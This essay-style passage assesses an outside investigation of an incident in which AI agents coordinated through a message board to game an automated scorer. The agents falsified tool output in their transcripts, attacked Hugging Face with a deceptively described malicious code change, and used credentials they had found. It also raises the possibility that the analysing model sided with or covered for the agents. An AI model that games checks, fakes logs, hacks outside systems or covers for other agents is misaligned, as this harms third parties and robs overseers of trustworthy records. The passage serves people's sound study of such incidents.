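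In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. They had better evidence than the timber manager, because the agents communicated in text and wrote down many of their reasons.

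### English words that outsiders can't follow

The agent that started the main message board opened it with a request for help: `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. Its task was to break into a program using a particular bug, which it called ARV010841. It had concluded that this couldn't work because the program throws away the faulty code's output. "No consumer" means that nothing uses this output, and "seek idea" is a request for suggestions.

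Someone who didn't know the agent's task would have little chance of understanding this. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared a context, since they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. The agents in GlossoGen had agreed on their code in writing, so an investigator could look it up. In this exchange, the closest thing to a key is the reasoning agents wrote before sending a message or after reading one.

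The investigators first took "PHASEONE", a word used on the message board, for a phase of some large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The name usually referred to a second agent, which had the same task as the board's founder and a larger budget. This agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through others. A reader who took PHASEONE for a phase could have understood most of the messages and still missed who was organising the work.

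They had also been unsure whether each name on the board always belonged to the same agent. By the third visit, they had nearly all the transcripts and could trace almost any message to its writer, which made them more confident that each name usually did.

Three people could just about have read the 63,000 messages. At 10 seconds each, that would take 175 hours, or about 58 hours per person. The transcripts were too long for them to read in full. Many ran to several million tokens, but even at an average of one million, they would total 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need over 30 years of full-time work to read that much.

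Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public. They used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. By the third visit, OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute, or 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes.

The investigators ran 12 searches of the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the entries that seemed relevant, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An AI analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked up the surrounding text where it seemed useful, and wrote a document with conclusions and examples. The investigators worked from these documents and checked passages by hand where they could.

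The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues write that they had to defer to these analysts to a substantial extent, even though the analysts were often unreliable. The researchers did not have time to make much use of the results from three of the 12 searches.

### The errors they know about

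Wijk and colleagues disclose many mistakes and doubtful results, often in footnotes. The table lists those that can be stated briefly.

| What the AI analysts had to do | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Make a figure for an early draft | Left out a large amount of data, which nobody noticed for some time |
| Compare two sets of transcripts | Reported differences that didn't exist |
| Look for anything interesting | Made many claims that didn't hold up |
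| Find agents that considered alerting a human | Found 10 cases, of which 3 to 6 were real |
| Find transcripts with false tool output | Missed several, including one from the board's founder |
| Date the first false tool output | Put it before the message board existed, probably wrongly |
| Build a database of messages | Collected about 110,000, which is probably too many |
| Find automatic messages set off by the scorer | Found 351, most of them probably false alarms |
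| Sort messages by project | Confused attempts to trick the scorer with attempts to alter logs |

The investigators handled the last problem by merging the two categories. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, had sorted the messages, and the investigators hadn't had time to check how much surrounding text it received with each one.

False positives are fairly easy to correct, because someone can read the 10 cases of agents that supposedly considered alerting a human and discard the wrong ones. They would have to read everything else to find the cases that a search missed. The errors that remain in the published account are therefore more likely to be omissions than false positives.

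The most worrying error was a subtler omission. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst's write-up didn't clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues call it substantially misleading. They then had a second analyst review the behaviour, and it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem because the other agents on the board had approved the change and, for all the agent knew, the code's owner might have too.

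The approval came from agents taking part in the attack, so it didn't give the agent Hugging Face's permission. The second analyst had judged the act by the participants' own standards. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often did this, uncritically adopting the perspective of whichever agent it was reading about. But a mild reading may well be right in another case, where an agent looked for an option that would seem "less suspicious". An analyst argued from the context that the agent was worried about an automatic filter, not a person.

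This tendency bears on one of the main findings. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents tried hard to fool the automated scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They base "rarely" on Sol's searches, which found only a few weak examples. Nobody measured what share of such acts Sol recognised. If it recognised only a quarter, there would be four times as many as it found. An earlier search for deception had missed the false tool output that a later search found in 96 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out stronger examples.

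They could have measured Sol's reliability by planting transcripts that contained known deceptive acts among the real transcripts and counting how many of those acts Sol reported. They don't describe such a test, and with six days on site they may not have had time for one.

The investigators did test the AI analysts' work on timing against known answers. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so an analyst estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. The investigators hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, and the tests came disproportionately from stretches with many known times. OpenAI then supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes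 of them.

So the evidence for when an agent acted is much better than the evidence for whether it meant to deceive anyone, although AI did most of the work on both.

Readers can easily miss this difference in a shorter account. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports the agents' most common reasons for joining the attack. The summary doesn't mention that AI analysts classified those reasons, or that the investigators had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. Both facts are in the full report, which the summary links to.

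### An analyst that had taken part

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it, and nearly all the others were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

The copies of Sol that analysed the transcripts had no memory of July and worked from the record, as an outside model would, but they had the same weights as some of the participants. If similar models understand one another's messages more easily, this may have helped them with the shorthand. It may also have given them the same view of what an agent is entitled to do, which would explain why an attack that other agents had approved didn't strike them as deceptive. Nobody can tell whether this explanation is right without a comparison with another model.

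Wijk and colleagues also considered whether Sol had deliberately misled them. Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and the researchers worried that reading about this might make it more inclined to side with the agents again. They saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed one.

An analyst could write the same mild summary whether it misjudged an act or was covering for a colleague, but the two problems need different remedies. Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better results by rewording their instructions, which makes sense if the problem was poor judgement. Better instructions would offer little protection against an analyst that was trying to mislead the researchers.

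The investigators couldn't question the research model, which was the main participant. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers had no access either. This makes sense as a safety measure.

The participants might not have been good witnesses anyway. The agent that founded the main board apparently believed that many others had discovered messaging at the same moment, and didn't fully realise that its own messages had inspired them. If asked how the board began, it could have given a sincere but mistaken answer. Another agent lost part of its memory when the system reset the environment it ran in. When it later came across its own messages on the board, it noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

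Losing the research model also meant that nobody could replay the exchange with a message changed. To estimate which messages had mattered most, Wijk and colleagues had Sol rate, from 1 to 5, how much each reader changed course after reading a message. They squared the ratings, so a 5 counted 25 times as much as a 1. Like failure attribution, this method infers a cause from a log. An agent that changed course after reading a message may have done so for another reason, such as something it had just discovered itself.

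### False entries and missing ones

At least 96 of the transcripts, or just over 7%, contain false tool output, meaning that the recorded result of a command isn't the real one. In one test, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The agents were developing this to convince the scorer that they had solved their tasks honestly.

All the cases that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators argue that they would probably also have seen some cases of medium severity if agents had gone on to falsify their records extensively, and they saw none. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on Sol's searches, which had missed some of the simple cases.

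False output in a log is a problem for any method that checks an account against that log. If an agent had planted a fake passing test result there and then reported success, a checker like FaithDetector would find the planted result and approve the report.

The record was also incomplete. To measure the gap, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For another 6, it found the agent that had probably written the message or the script behind it, and for the last one it found no agent. A person can check a match by opening the transcript at that point, which makes this one of the more trustworthy results the AI analysts produced.

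Wijk and colleagues conclude that their transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the 95% interval for the share of messages with an exact match is about 86% to 97%. Resets had erased some of the missing activity, and some transcripts broke off early. The 90% figure excludes messages agents exchanged elsewhere, such as by sharing files on an outside service, though searches of the transcripts suggested these were a small minority.

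Coverage had been much worse on the earlier visits, when the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled 15 messages about the attack and could trace only 3 to an author. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Wijk and colleagues did not learn that agents had successfully falsified tool output until they received the larger set. An account based on the first set would have left this out despite including plenty of genuine quotations.

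The origins of the exchange are harder to reconstruct. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, but on 6 July OpenAI replaced the service that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before then, and they report that, according to OpenAI, the switch erased the old messages. But OpenAI writes in its own report that it preserved the old system's storage, so copies may still exist.

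Even the investigators' notes have gaps. They wrote some passages after leaving OpenAI's premises, when they could no longer look things up. They had lost track of which agent wrote one quotation, and they couldn't confirm that an agent that had promised to sacrifice its own task for an experiment had done so.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance to limit the investigation to seven questions. The excluded topics include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. OpenAI requested one of the seven questions, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. A critic could argue that this question directs attention to a faulty test and away from how OpenAI trained its model.

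Wijk and colleagues state these limits, and a narrow investigation can still be accurate about what it covers. OpenAI also twice invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data, when it could have let them publish a weaker report. But their silence on training is not evidence that training wasn't to blame. The list of questions they had earlier published for such investigations included the origin of the behaviour in training.

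OpenAI could also remove any information from the text that wasn't already public, and it commented on structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and allowed only paraphrases of others. Each paraphrase adds another account that readers have to trust, and Wijk and colleagues mark places where they weren't sure what the original meant.

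In their defence, they took no payment apart from the free credits, and they state at the front of the report that OpenAI made no unmarked redactions that were important to their conclusions. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating the redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. Any effect probably shows more in the tone and emphasis than in the numbers.

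The choice of Sol is harder to defend, because the main analyst of the incident was one of the OpenAI models that had caused it. Wijk and colleagues reply that the work would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. OpenAI also had to switch off filters that had at first stopped Sol from discussing cyberattacks, and another company's model might have refused for similar reasons.

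That explains why the investigators used AI, but not why they used only OpenAI's. Rights to the data may have been an obstacle, though they don't say so. Having another developer's model review just 50 of the episodes that Sol summarised, including the malicious code change, would have given them some idea of whether the mild summaries were peculiar to Sol.

### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. The two accounts largely agree on the sequence of events, and their times for several key moments are within minutes of each other. But they aren't fully independent, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work, and the investigators relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence, as it would be if A and B had the same information when the manager questioned them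 separately.

The two accounts differ on a simple fact. Wijk and colleagues report that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials at around 09:40 on 10 July. OpenAI reports that it found 14, at 09:41. OpenAI's timeline describes all 14 as valid, so expiry of the other 12 wouldn't explain the difference. Nothing important depends on the number, but the disagreement shows that even careful accounts can differ about what an agent did, which should be the easiest kind of claim to settle from a log.

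The two reports also seem to disagree about the logs. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Neither report explains the difference, but both statements could be true if graders and monitors use a different log from the one in the transcripts. Alternatively, OpenAI may mean that nobody altered a log after it was written. An unaltered log can still contain a false result, because it stores whatever the tool appeared to return.

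OpenAI's report adds good evidence on why agents turned to the message board. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

This comparison fits the investigators' view that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and it doesn't depend on an AI analyst's opinion or on the reasons agents gave. It can't show how much the tasks themselves led agents to join the board, because agents also joined more often when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer, and agents with unsolved tasks probably worked longer.

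The most important disagreement is about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. An AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, but 89 also wanted solutions or transcripts of other attempts. When asked to pick one main motive, the analyst chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since a transcript of another attempt could reveal both a solution and how it was scored.

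The agents had already worked out how to compute the answers they were supposed to capture, so they had little need to steal them. This favours their account. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, but the belief could still have been the real reason they held back.

An experiment could help decide between the two accounts. Someone could run agents on impossible tasks in a sealed environment and tell half of them exactly how a strict scorer works. If the original agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer, the informed half should make far fewer attempts to break into places that might hold it. The explanation should make little difference if they were mainly looking for solutions. OpenAI has since built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure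 during ExploitGym, so it may already have most of what it needs. It would have to use Sol or another model unless it was willing to switch the research model back on.
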